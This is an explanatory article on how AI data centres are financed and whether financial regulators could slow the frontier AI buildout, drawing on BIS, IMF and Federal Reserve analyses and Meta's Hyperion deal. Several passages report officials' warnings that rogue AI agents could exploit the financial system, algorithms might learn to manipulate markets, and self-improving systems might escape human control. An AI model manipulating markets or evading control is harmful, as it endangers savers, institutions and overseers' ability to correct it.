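# Financial stability regulation as a means of slowing the frontier AI buildout

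## How AI data centres are financed and what financial regulators control

Financial stability regulation is the set of rules and powers that governments use to keep one lender's failure from spreading to other lenders and the wider economy. It governs how much a bank may lend to one customer, how large a loss the bank must be able to absorb, and what it must report. Governments strengthened much of it after the crisis of 2008, when losses on American mortgages brought down banks in several countries. Companies now borrow heavily to build the data centres where developers train and run AI models. West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI debt issuance would pass $500 billion in 2026. An authority that can restrain lending may therefore be able to restrain construction, which matters to anyone who thinks that frontier AI, the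 most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is advancing faster than people can learn to make it safe.

AI data centres require large sums because their equipment is expensive. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. Chips also age faster than buildings. Judge, in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, puts their useful life at three to five years, so a lender who takes them as security needs to be repaid quickly.

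Van Nieuwerburgh scaled that cost up to the 200 gigawatts that American developers could add by 2032 and estimated a total of $8.2 trillion. Other versions of the estimate came to $10.3 trillion and nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that shortages of power and chips may stop developers from completing all of this capacity.

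### Where the money comes from

Until recently, hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, built data centres mostly with profits from their existing businesses. They also rented space from landlords who, according to Fortune (2025), combined their own money with debt. Spending has outgrown this arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, that the five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026, outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

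A company short of cash can sell new shares, but *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) gives three reasons why the big technology companies might avoid this: AI share prices swing widely, investors will buy a large issue only during short periods, and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes.

Corporate bonds are the usual alternative. A bond is a loan that the company splits into tradeable pieces and promises to repay from its whole business, whatever happens to any one data centre. Hyperscalers have borrowed more through bonds than in any other way, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of it repayable after more than five years.

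Banks come in earlier, making construction loans, alone or in groups, that they expect longer-term lenders to take over. These loans have become so large that banks struggle to keep them. The Decoder described a $38 billion package for Oracle data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, and reported that major banks were reaching their internal risk limits and looking for other investors to share the risk. One method is a significant risk transfer, in which investors agree, for a fee, to bear part of the losses on a set of loans that the bank keeps. By October 2026, sharing the risk had become harder. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, described bankers struggling to pass AI risk to insurers and other investors, and double-digit yields on some AI infrastructure debt. Lenders had therefore begun to limit their AI lending before any regulator told them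 to.

Private credit means loans from investment funds and other non-banks, outside the public bond markets. The fund negotiates directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan until it falls due. Aldasoro and colleagues think this suits data centres because a fund can agree terms that allow for late construction or a delayed power connection, which a bank or bond buyer may refuse. Investors in these funds typically commit their money for four to eight years, so they cannot withdraw it overnight as bank depositors can.

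Much private credit reaches the data centre through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. The vehicle's owners put in some money, and it borrows the rest to build the data centre. A hyperscaler then signs a long lease, or a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. These payments repay the lenders, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known case.

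Two further channels, securitisation and loans secured on chips, depend more on the asset than on the company. In securitisation, a financier pools loans or rents from data centres and sells investors claims on the income. Van Nieuwerburgh points out a familiar weakness of this practice, which is that a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check it. Loans secured on chips resemble aircraft leases, except that chips lose their value much sooner and their price depends on what the next generation of models requires.

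Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025 to 2028 gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of nearly $3 trillion in spending, the companies would provide $1.4 trillion themselves. Private credit would supply $800 billion, corporate bonds $200 billion, securitisation $150 billion, and private equity and other sources $350 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues cited these figures in a letter of January 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

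Morgan Stanley's four-year forecast for bond financing already looks too low. Hyperscalers issued $100 billion of bonds in 2025, and Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, counted $140 billion of net issuance by AI-linked companies with good credit ratings in the first months of 2026. The two counts cover somewhat different companies, but together they exceed the forecast. The amount raised through bonds matters for regulation because authorities have less say over who borrows in the bond market than over who borrows from a bank.

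### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI laboratories

A hyperscaler funds data centres first with its own cash, then with bonds, leases and special-purpose vehicles. Its strong credit rating gives it access to all of these, so it can turn to another source if one becomes unavailable. It tends to buy the chips itself and have outsiders finance the building and its power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt to cover 70 to 80 per cent of the value of the building and power supply, a far higher share than in the buildout as a whole.

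Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and most have no older business to fund them. CoreWeave, among the largest, had borrowed more than $14 billion by late 2025. According to the senators' letter, much of neoclouds' spending is funded by private credit and junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with weak credit ratings. In 2024 the private lenders Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave. Nvidia, which makes the chips, owns a significant stake in CoreWeave and has promised to pay for capacity that the company cannot sell. A neocloud without such a backer has few other sources of funding if lenders withdraw. 金融界 reported a warning from Elon Musk that hundreds of neoclouds could fail if they cannot get new financing.

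AI laboratories, the companies that develop the models, show up least in the debt figures. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, and could not have supported borrowing on this scale alone. They raise money from investors instead. Slok counted $220 billion of venture capital for AI companies in the first months of 2026, against $33 billion for all others. The laboratories sign contracts for computing, which they plan to pay for with investors' money and the revenue they hope to earn. West lists OpenAI's contracts as $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. The suppliers then borrow against these contracts, so they owe most of the debt behind frontier models.

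### Who supervises the lenders

No single authority oversees all this lending. Each kind of lender has its own supervisors, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Lender | Main authorities | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | US: Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies. UK: Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. Euro area: European Central Bank, for the largest banks | Require information, run stress tests, cap exposures, raise capital requirements, issue guidance |
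| Life insurers | US: state insurance departments. UK: Prudential Regulation Authority. EU: national supervisors | Require information, set capital by type of asset, restrict some investments, run stress tests |
| Private credit funds | US: Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), through the fund managers. UK: Financial Conduct Authority. EU: national regulators | Require information and disclosure to investors; EU law also limits borrowing by funds that make loans |
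| Bond investors | SEC and its counterparts abroad for what the borrower discloses; separate bodies for pension funds and mutual funds | Require disclosure and police how funds treat their savers; no general power to cap what a company borrows |

Supervisors need to know who has lent to whom before they can set sensible limits, although gathering this information does not directly restrain anyone. A stress test estimates what a firm would lose in a hypothetical crisis. A bank that does badly may have to hold more capital, which discourages the kinds of loans that caused the losses in the test. A large-exposure limit caps what a bank may lend to one borrower or connected group at a share of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses first.

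Capital requirements discourage risky lending by making it more expensive for banks. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the loan is, and must fund a set fraction of the result with capital. If the minimum is 8 per cent, a $100 loan needs $8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 per cent and $12 at 150 per cent. Capital costs the bank more than deposits do, so when a loan requires more of it, the bank will charge the borrower more or lend elsewhere. Supervisors can also use a gentler tool, guidance, which describes the lending they consider prudent. Their examiners question banks that depart from it.

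Private credit funds and bond buyers largely escape the strong tools in the first row of the table. Judge points out that credit in general now comes less from banks than from bond markets, securitisation and non-bank lenders. Supervisors can still reach some of it indirectly. Bank supervisors can make the credit lines that banks provide to the special-purpose vehicles more expensive, and supervisors can also act through the life insurers that buy the debt. Slok, who works for Apollo, a large private lender, regards money from insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds as stabilising, since none of them faces a run of depositors. He may be right, but a sovereign wealth fund answers to its own government, and no American or European bank supervisor can tell it what to buy.

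Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, whereas supervision of single firms aims to ensure that each can survive its own losses. Twenty banks might each hold a sound loan to a different data centre. If the same two hyperscalers rent all twenty sites, a single change of plan could hurt every bank at once, and an examiner who looked at only one bank would miss the risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists the tools that banking authorities developed for such shared risks after 2008, including capital buffers that rise when credit grows quickly and stricter rules for firms whose failure would threaten the system.

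In the United States the task falls to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a non-bank lender under Federal Reserve supervision if the lender's distress would endanger the financial system. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury bureau that supports FSOC, can compel firms to hand over data. But regulators may not want to use these powers. Mehta notes that FSOC tightened its process for designating such lenders in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change. Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a complaint that American regulators had relaxed equity requirements, removed curbs on lending to heavily indebted companies and paid less attention to weaknesses across the financial system.

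Interest-rate policy is a separate tool, normally used to control inflation. Raising rates makes borrowing more expensive for house buyers and data centres alike. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, warns against using higher rates to address AI debt, because they could bring down borrowers whose debts the Federal Reserve does not yet understand, and could drive investment abroad permanently. Gomes wants the Fed to study the lending far more closely, but also argues that "central bankers have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding". This objection also applies to a capital charge aimed at data centres, which would come close to making such a choice.

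### The claim in four premises

The case for using financial regulation to make AI safer rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The buildout depends on outside finance.
2. Financial regulators can reach that finance.
3. Lenders outside their reach will not replace the money that regulators hold back.
4. Less building means safer AI.

There is good evidence that companies need outside finance to build at the pace they plan. The evidence that they need it to build at all is much weaker, since hyperscalers would still have well over a trillion dollars of their own to spend by 2028. Financial regulators have the most control over banks, which supply only part of the debt. When rules tighten, lending can move from regulated firms to others, which economists call leakage, and this market has many kinds of lenders that could take over.

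Several partial limits on regulators' reach can combine to make their effect on building small. Suppose outside finance pays for half of all building, regulators block a fifth of that finance, and other lenders replace half of what is blocked. Building then falls by 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5), or by less if the companies spend more of their own cash. The numbers are invented, but they show how a rule that looks severe to a bank could barely slow construction.

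Financial data cannot settle whether less building would make AI safer. PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* suggests that if funding tightened, developers might ration training runs, slow the growth of their models, or prioritise paying customers over research. Any of these could slow frontier AI development. The same article predicts that dependence on debt will favour the companies with the cheapest capital, which could leave fewer companies in control of frontier AI. It is debatable whether that would be safer.

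### Who has proposed it

Few people in AI policy have explicitly proposed using financial stability regulation to slow the frontier AI buildout. Those who want financial authorities to act on AI lending mostly aim to protect savers and taxpayers, and proposals to slow AI usually target the developers.

The most concrete plan for the financial authorities is a bill that Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June 2026. It would require the OFR to collect data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on their exposure to AI companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). FSOC would publish the findings and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The bill does not limit lending, and its sponsors speak of preventing a financial crisis but do not mention dangerous models. Warren and Senator Jack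 Reed had earlier called for a stress test of private credit as a whole, according to Bloomberg's *Warren Demands Private Credit Stress Test After Big Bankruptcies* (2025). Tech Policy Press published a narrower proposal that the SEC should make cloud companies report how much of their revenue comes from businesses they partly own.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would go further. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes that federal policymakers keep pension funds and other important institutions out of speculative securities linked to data centres, if necessary by making them sell their holdings. This would leave less money for building data centres. But the institute's reasons, given in *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, concern retirement savings, insurance policies and the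 wider economy, so any slowing of AI would be a side effect.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper on the environmental costs of data centres, argues that authorities should regulate the flow of capital into generative AI and make investors justify it in terms of democratically defined public needs. The paper is concerned with energy, water and public purpose rather than financial stability.

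An essay in Nepal News starts from existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It proposes that large asset owners supply capital only to AI companies that meet set standards of oversight. Its model is the Sullivan Principles of 1977, through which investors put pressure on American firms in apartheid South Africa. The asset owners would act by agreement among themselves, and no regulator would compel them.

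Other writers borrow from financial regulation without proposing controls on lenders. Mehta proposes that AI laboratories meet safety requirements that increase with the computing power, autonomy and reach of their models, much as a bank's required capital increases with the risk of its loans. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites financial services as a precedent for regulating frontier AI companies as entities rather than regulating each model. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) considers controls on the payments that AI agents make.

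People who want to slow AI usually propose restricting its development or the construction of data centres directly. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a government order that developers temporarily stop improving their models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticises a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data centre construction. A government that has decided to slow AI can give such orders itself, without using financial regulation. If it has not decided to, a bank supervisor who restricted credit for that purpose would be making the decision in the government's place.

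## What the IMF, the BIS and central banks have found about AI debt

Central banks and international financial institutions published several analyses of AI debt in 2026, and they became more worried as the borrowing grew. In January, three BIS economists called the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate". In June, the BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could lead to "a protracted investment bust". In November, the Federal Reserve included a separate section on data centre borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report*, which none of the previous five editions had. These analyses are the best evidence available on how far the buildout depends on outside finance and who would lose money if it failed.

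### What private lenders have at stake

For the January estimate, Aldasoro and colleagues searched a commercial database of private credit deals for loans to companies it classes as artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. Outstanding loans to these companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and from less than 1 per cent of private credit lending to almost 8 per cent. If AI investment grows as forecasters expect, the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

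Several findings made the risk look moderate. About a fifth of private credit funds had lent to an AI-related company, but these loans made up only about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending. The buildout was also small compared with some earlier booms. Spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1 per cent of American GDP in mid-2025, roughly the same share as the shale boom of the 2010s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to their economies.

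The interest rates were less reassuring. Private lenders charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, against 6.1 points for other borrowers, although the average AI loan was nearly twice as large ($169 million against $90 million). Lenders seemed to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders valued them as if they would earn exceptionally high profits. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future earnings. But both could be right. A company with a small chance of enormous profits and a fair chance of failure can be worth a lot to shareholders, who share in the profits, and still be a mediocre borrower, because a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest.

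The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, used a broader category that covered both AI and information technology companies. It reported that direct lending funds, which dominate private credit, had quadrupled their lending to these companies in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. The difference from January's 8 per cent probably comes more from counting the extra technology companies than from six months of growth.

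The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, examined private credit as a whole in May. It put the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with a concentration in technology. It also counted about $220 billion of direct bank exposure through credit lines, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). This sum includes money that banks have promised but not yet lent, which matters in a crisis because funds short of cash tend to draw on all their credit lines at once.

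How much a lender recovers from a failed borrower depends on what the security is worth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussed this in its April 2026 report on global financial stability, in boxes on data centres as commercial property and on hyperscalers' obsolescence risk. An office block usually outlasts the loan that paid for it, but most of a data centre's cost goes on chips and other equipment, much of which may be close to worthless by the time a loan falls due. The average private loan to an AI company runs for 4.7 years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The loss of value is manageable for a lender who collects steady repayments, but a lender who expects a lump sum at the end is relying on somebody else to refinance the borrower.

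Hyperscalers' leases make these loans look safer. Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit*, an October BIS bulletin, that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of AI infrastructure. According to Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*, the bulletin traces how data centre vehicles turn a hyperscaler's lease into debt with a credit rating. An insurer that would not lend to an unknown developer may buy debt that Microsoft's or Meta's rent will repay, even if it already holds other developers' debt that depends on the same tenant. Eren and two colleagues had already pointed out in March that these structures were tying insurers and private credit funds more closely to the hyperscalers, as Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026)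 reported.

### The Federal Reserve's figures

The Fed's November report has the largest numbers, but they are easy to misread because they count different things. The seven companies in the table are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. "Public debt" here means debt that companies sell in public markets, not government borrowing.

| Amount | What the Fed counted | Kind of figure |
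|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | Debt that companies issued for advanced computing, up to October 2026 | New borrowing during a period |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers had not yet repaid in October 2026 | Amount owed at a date |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of the seven companies | Amount owed at a date |
| Over $1 trillion | Leases that the seven companies had signed but that had not yet begun | Future payments, undiscounted |
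| Over $2 trillion | The seven companies' take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Largest possible future payments, undiscounted |
| Close to $1 trillion | Exposure of the largest American bank holding companies to large technology firms, data centre developers, AI-related special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles and utilities | Lenders' exposure |

A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. These guarantees, the leases and the take-or-pay contracts make up the $3 trillion of commitments in the headline of *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Accounting rules keep most of these commitments out of the companies' reported debt.

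Accounts differ slightly on when the seven companies' debt passed $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that it had done so by the second quarter. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in mid-November that it would do so before the end of the year.

Adding the rows together would mislead, because the same money can appear in more than one of them. In an invented example, a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for $1 billion a year over 20 years. The developer sells $9 billion of bonds to pay for construction, and a large American bank buys them all. The lease adds $20 billion to the Fed's count of future payments, the bonds add $9 billion to new borrowing, and the bank's holding adds $9 billion to its exposure. The total is $38 billion, but the bank has lent only $9 billion, which the rent will repay.

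The lease figure also overstates what the leases cost in today's money, because a payment due in 20 years costs a company less than the same payment now. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the 20 payments, which total $20 billion, are worth about $11.5 billion today. The guarantee figure needs even more caution, because a company pays nothing on a residual value guarantee if the asset keeps its value. That is why Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value".

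The bank figure includes much that has little to do with AI. A utility that supplies a data centre also supplies homes and factories, and a private credit fund may have only 5% of its money in AI. But the list of borrowers leaves out life insurers, so the figure may miss bank loans to insurers that have bought data centre debt.

For a regulator who wanted to slow construction, the total exposure would matter less than its make-up. A credit line to Microsoft and a construction loan to a small developer both count as exposure, but only the developer would have to leave a building unfinished if the bank withdrew.

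The Fed's figures do show that borrowing has become important to the buildout very quickly. Companies issued $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in all of 2023, about a fifth of the amount they had issued by October 2026. Such debt rose from less than 6 per cent to about 31 per cent of borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings over the same period. Off-balance-sheet commitments have grown as well. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the credit rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, equal to 113 per cent of their adjusted debt. The Fed's figure for the middle of 2026 is over $1 trillion, but it covers seven companies, so not all of the difference is growth.

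### Why companies may build too much

According to the BIS, sensible companies might overspend because many of them seem to believe that a few firms with the best technology will end up with most of the market. Each company spends to improve its own chance of being among those firms, and much of that spending only offsets what its rivals spend.

Economists call this a contest. In the textbook version, *n* equal companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each company does best by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Five companies competing for a $1 trillion prize would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion together, leaving a joint surplus of $200 billion. If the prize turned out to be worth half as much, they would jointly lose $300 billion, even though each had made a reasonable decision given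 what it believed.

The BIS's own model adds debt and investments between the companies. It calculates the sector's surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) for total spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as spending rises, and it can become negative in the pessimistic scenario, in which AI proves half as productive as companies hoped and some of the finance is withdrawn.

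Shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment make the problem worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies and must keep paying even if demand turns out to be weak.

Circular financing makes it harder to tell how strong demand is. In these deals, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys shares in an AI laboratory or neocloud, which promises to buy chips or computing from its new shareholder. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can report $10 billion of sales before anyone outside the arrangement has paid for any AI. The deal is sound if paying users eventually arrive. If they don't, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer, and any lender who relied on those sales as evidence of demand will have misjudged it.

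The BIS examined multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026 and concluded that circular deals and outsourced data centres accounted for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. Makers of graphics chips also often support their customers' borrowing by guaranteeing the residual value of the chips that those customers pledge to lenders, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report written for a Chinese business news site.

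The contest model is the closest thing in these official analyses to an economic case for slower building. If the companies are spending partly to cancel out each other's efforts, a limit that bound all of them could leave them better off as a group. The BIS does not include such a limit among its priorities. Its model also measures only money, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a race with no wasted spending could still produce dangerous systems.

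### How a fall in AI revenue would reach lenders

If an AI laboratory earns much less than it expected and cannot pay for all the computing it has ordered, the consequences depend on the supplier.

If an AI laboratory cuts back, the neocloud that supplies it may have no other large customer and lose the income it had promised to its lenders. If other laboratories are cutting back too, the chips the neocloud pledged as collateral fall in price at the same time, and a chip maker that guaranteed their value has to pay. The Fed concluded that large technology companies could end up bearing weaker firms' losses in this way, and that their real exposure is therefore larger than their balance sheets suggest.

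A hyperscaler can keep paying its bondholders from its older businesses, but it would probably respond by building less, which would hurt its suppliers. The BIS singles out engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are comparatively weak, and expects that many borrowers along the supply chain would struggle to replace the lost revenue. Developers are also at risk because long leases often contain exit clauses, and a hyperscaler that uses one leaves the developer with a specialised building and a debt. The terms of these deals are rarely public, and the BIS warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once, in which case some lenders would have less security than they thought.

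Developers' riskiest debt belongs mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses, often with ordinary savers' money) and other private lenders. According to 樊, the Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers was high by historical standards and that business development companies were limiting withdrawals as more money left than came in. Banks were in better condition, with capital near record levels, and the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient. Banks, which supervisors control most closely, are therefore the lenders least likely to fail in an AI bust.

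Losses could still reach banks indirectly, because banks lend to private credit funds and both have ties to the same insurers. In an extract from its financial stability review, the European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a "severe shock" to global private credit and found limited direct losses for euro-area financial institutions. The wider effects were larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB was concerned that private credit could become a more serious source of losses if exposures grew quickly and AI companies then earned less than lenders expected.

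The stock market could spread the damage much further. American shares make up about 64 per cent of a leading global index, and American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did before the crash of 2000. A steep fall in AI companies' shares would make many people poorer and lead them to spend less. Investors who have lost money on shares also tend to demand higher interest from companies, especially weaker ones. The BIS fears that a fall in share prices could freeze corporate credit in this way. Some private credit funds that are open to ordinary savers have already sold assets to meet withdrawal requests, though their contracts did not oblige them to. If such funds stopped lending, many of the businesses that lost credit would be small and medium-sized firms with no connection to AI.

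Barr added that secrecy could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who cannot tell which insurers hold bad data centre debt may avoid all of them.

Some Fed officials were less concerned. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in a summer interview that he was "not as worried" about leverage because the companies doing most of the borrowing had high earnings, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). His argument is a good one for hyperscalers' bonds, but it applies less well to neoclouds or to a developer whose tenant may leave.

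In the autumn, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms to name the main risks to the financial system. Twenty of them (87 per cent) mentioned AI, up from 10 of 20 (50 per cent) in the spring. The survey is weak evidence about lending specifically, because the samples were small and the concerns about AI included cyberattacks and high share prices as well as debt.

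### The comparison with the telecom boom

In November the Fed compared the data centre buildout with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when American companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. They built more than their customers would pay for, and many went bankrupt in the early 2000s. The BIS compared the buildout with a longer list of booms, including the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real technological advance, attracted more capital than the eventual profits could justify, and ended in a fall in investment and a recession.

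The AI boom and the boom of the 1990s are similar in size, though the comparison depends on what one counts. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues found that spending on data centres and chip factories had risen only about half as much, relative to GDP, as spending on information technology did in the 1990s. Their figures stop in mid-2025, and the 1990s total includes computers and software that ordinary businesses bought. The Fed compared AI investment with telecom investment alone and concluded that the current pace could soon exceed that of the earlier boom. Slok, the Apollo economist, estimated that the buildout is less than half the size of the housing boom that preceded the 2008 crisis, when housing investment peaked at 6.6 per cent of GDP.

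The main difference is that the companies behind the AI boom had strong cash flows, while many telecom companies had no comparable income. The AI companies carried much less debt than other American firms for most of the past decade, and the Fed found that their cash flows had limited their need to borrow until 2026. A hyperscaler is therefore less likely to go bankrupt, but it is also harder for a financial regulator to slow down, since it can keep building with its own cash. Neoclouds are much more like the telecom companies of the 1990s, since they borrow to build capacity in the hope that customers will come.

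The equipment differs too. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, and other companies could buy it cheaply after the bankruptcies and use it. A data centre's building and power connection would also survive a bust, but its chips would be out of date within a few years. Creditors would therefore have to sell quickly, and the buyers would get less lasting benefit.

Small investment booms can still do a lot of harm. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The largest fall followed the dot-com boom, which was one of the smaller booms relative to GDP. This may be because share prices had risen much further than investment. AI companies' shares are also expensive today.

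### What the authorities want done

None of these bodies has asked for a limit on borrowing for data centres. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend no policy. The BIS's priorities in *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, are stable prices, sounder public finances, structural reforms and stronger financial stability "beyond the banking perimeter". The last would mean closer oversight of the funds and insurers that provide much of the riskier AI finance, so that they could bear losses without harming everybody else.

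The Fed relies on its existing tools. Its annual stress test covers the large banks' exposures, and its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun to model several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. The Bank of England has been running an exercise on private markets. These efforts are meant to help lenders survive a collapse in AI spending, and the authorities have left companies and their investors to decide how much to spend.

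Measures to make the financial system more resilient can also restrain the AI buildout somewhat. For example, requiring insurers to hold more capital against data centre debt would make borrowing more expensive for developers. But a supervisor whose aim is resilience has no reason to go further once the insurers can bear the loss. Someone who wanted to slow frontier AI would want the limits to remain, and perhaps to tighten, even if every lender were safe.

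### Whether they see AI itself as a danger

Financial authorities do discuss the dangers of AI systems, some at length. In the November speech where he described the $3 trillion of commitments, Barr warned that cyberattackers using AI, "or even rogue AI agents", could exploit weaknesses in the financial system, in the words of Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also feared that trading models would all react alike, that algorithms might learn to manipulate markets, and that AI agents moving customers' deposits could speed up a bank run. He said developers struggle to make their models well controlled and explainable.

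Senior figures at the Bank of England have raised similar concerns. Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 group of large economies in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". His deputy, Sarah Breeden, said in June that her main worry was the hacking abilities of autonomous agents. She proposed better cyber defences, updated regulation, more advanced stress tests and possibly safety mechanisms similar to kill switches, according to *BoE*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

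EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that ECB vice president Boris Vujčić listed changes in AI funding alongside cyber threats and dependence on a few technology providers. His colleague Cornelia Holthausen argued that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

The BIS considered more radical possibilities in its annual report, including AI systems that improve their own abilities. In one scenario, such systems accelerate economic growth without limit while workers' share of income falls towards zero. In another, people who have lost their jobs can no longer buy what the machines produce, and growth eventually drops below its old rate. The BIS examined the effects on growth, wages and interest rates, but did not discuss whether people could keep control of the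 systems.

Barr and Breeden would respond to dangerous AI mainly with better controls on its use in finance, and they treat AI debt as a separate problem. An advocate of slowing AI could try to connect the two by arguing that more capable models make a catastrophic attack on the banking system more likely. Limiting the credit that pays for those models would then serve a central bank's ordinary purpose of preventing financial crises. But a central bank has more direct ways to guard against such an attack, such as requiring banks to repair their software and test their defences. It would have to show that these measures were not enough before it could justify restricting loans to a data centre.

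## Meta's Hyperion data centre and the limits of disclosure

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-documented case of a hyperscaler building with money that another company borrowed. In such deals, the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in the borrower, a special-purpose vehicle, and signs a long lease. It may also add a guarantee. In March 2026, three BIS economists called this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligations work much like debt but stay largely off its balance sheet. Hyperion follows this pattern closely, and Meta has published enough about it to show how much an outsider can learn from public records.

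### Who owns the campus and who lent the money

Meta (2025) announced the deal in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, hold 80 per cent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta holds the rest. The partners agreed to pay their shares of the development costs, which total about $27 billion and include the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips. Meta contributed land and partly built facilities, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

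Blue Owl borrowed most of its share through a vehicle called Beignet Investor. Some reports use that name for the joint venture itself. According to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a compilation of documents and press reports, Beignet sold $27.3 billion of 6.581 per cent notes due in May 2049. It repays them gradually, so it won't have to refinance a large sum at the end. The Information put the total debt and equity at nearly $30 billion, which suggests that Blue Owl's investors supplied less than $3 billion in equity.

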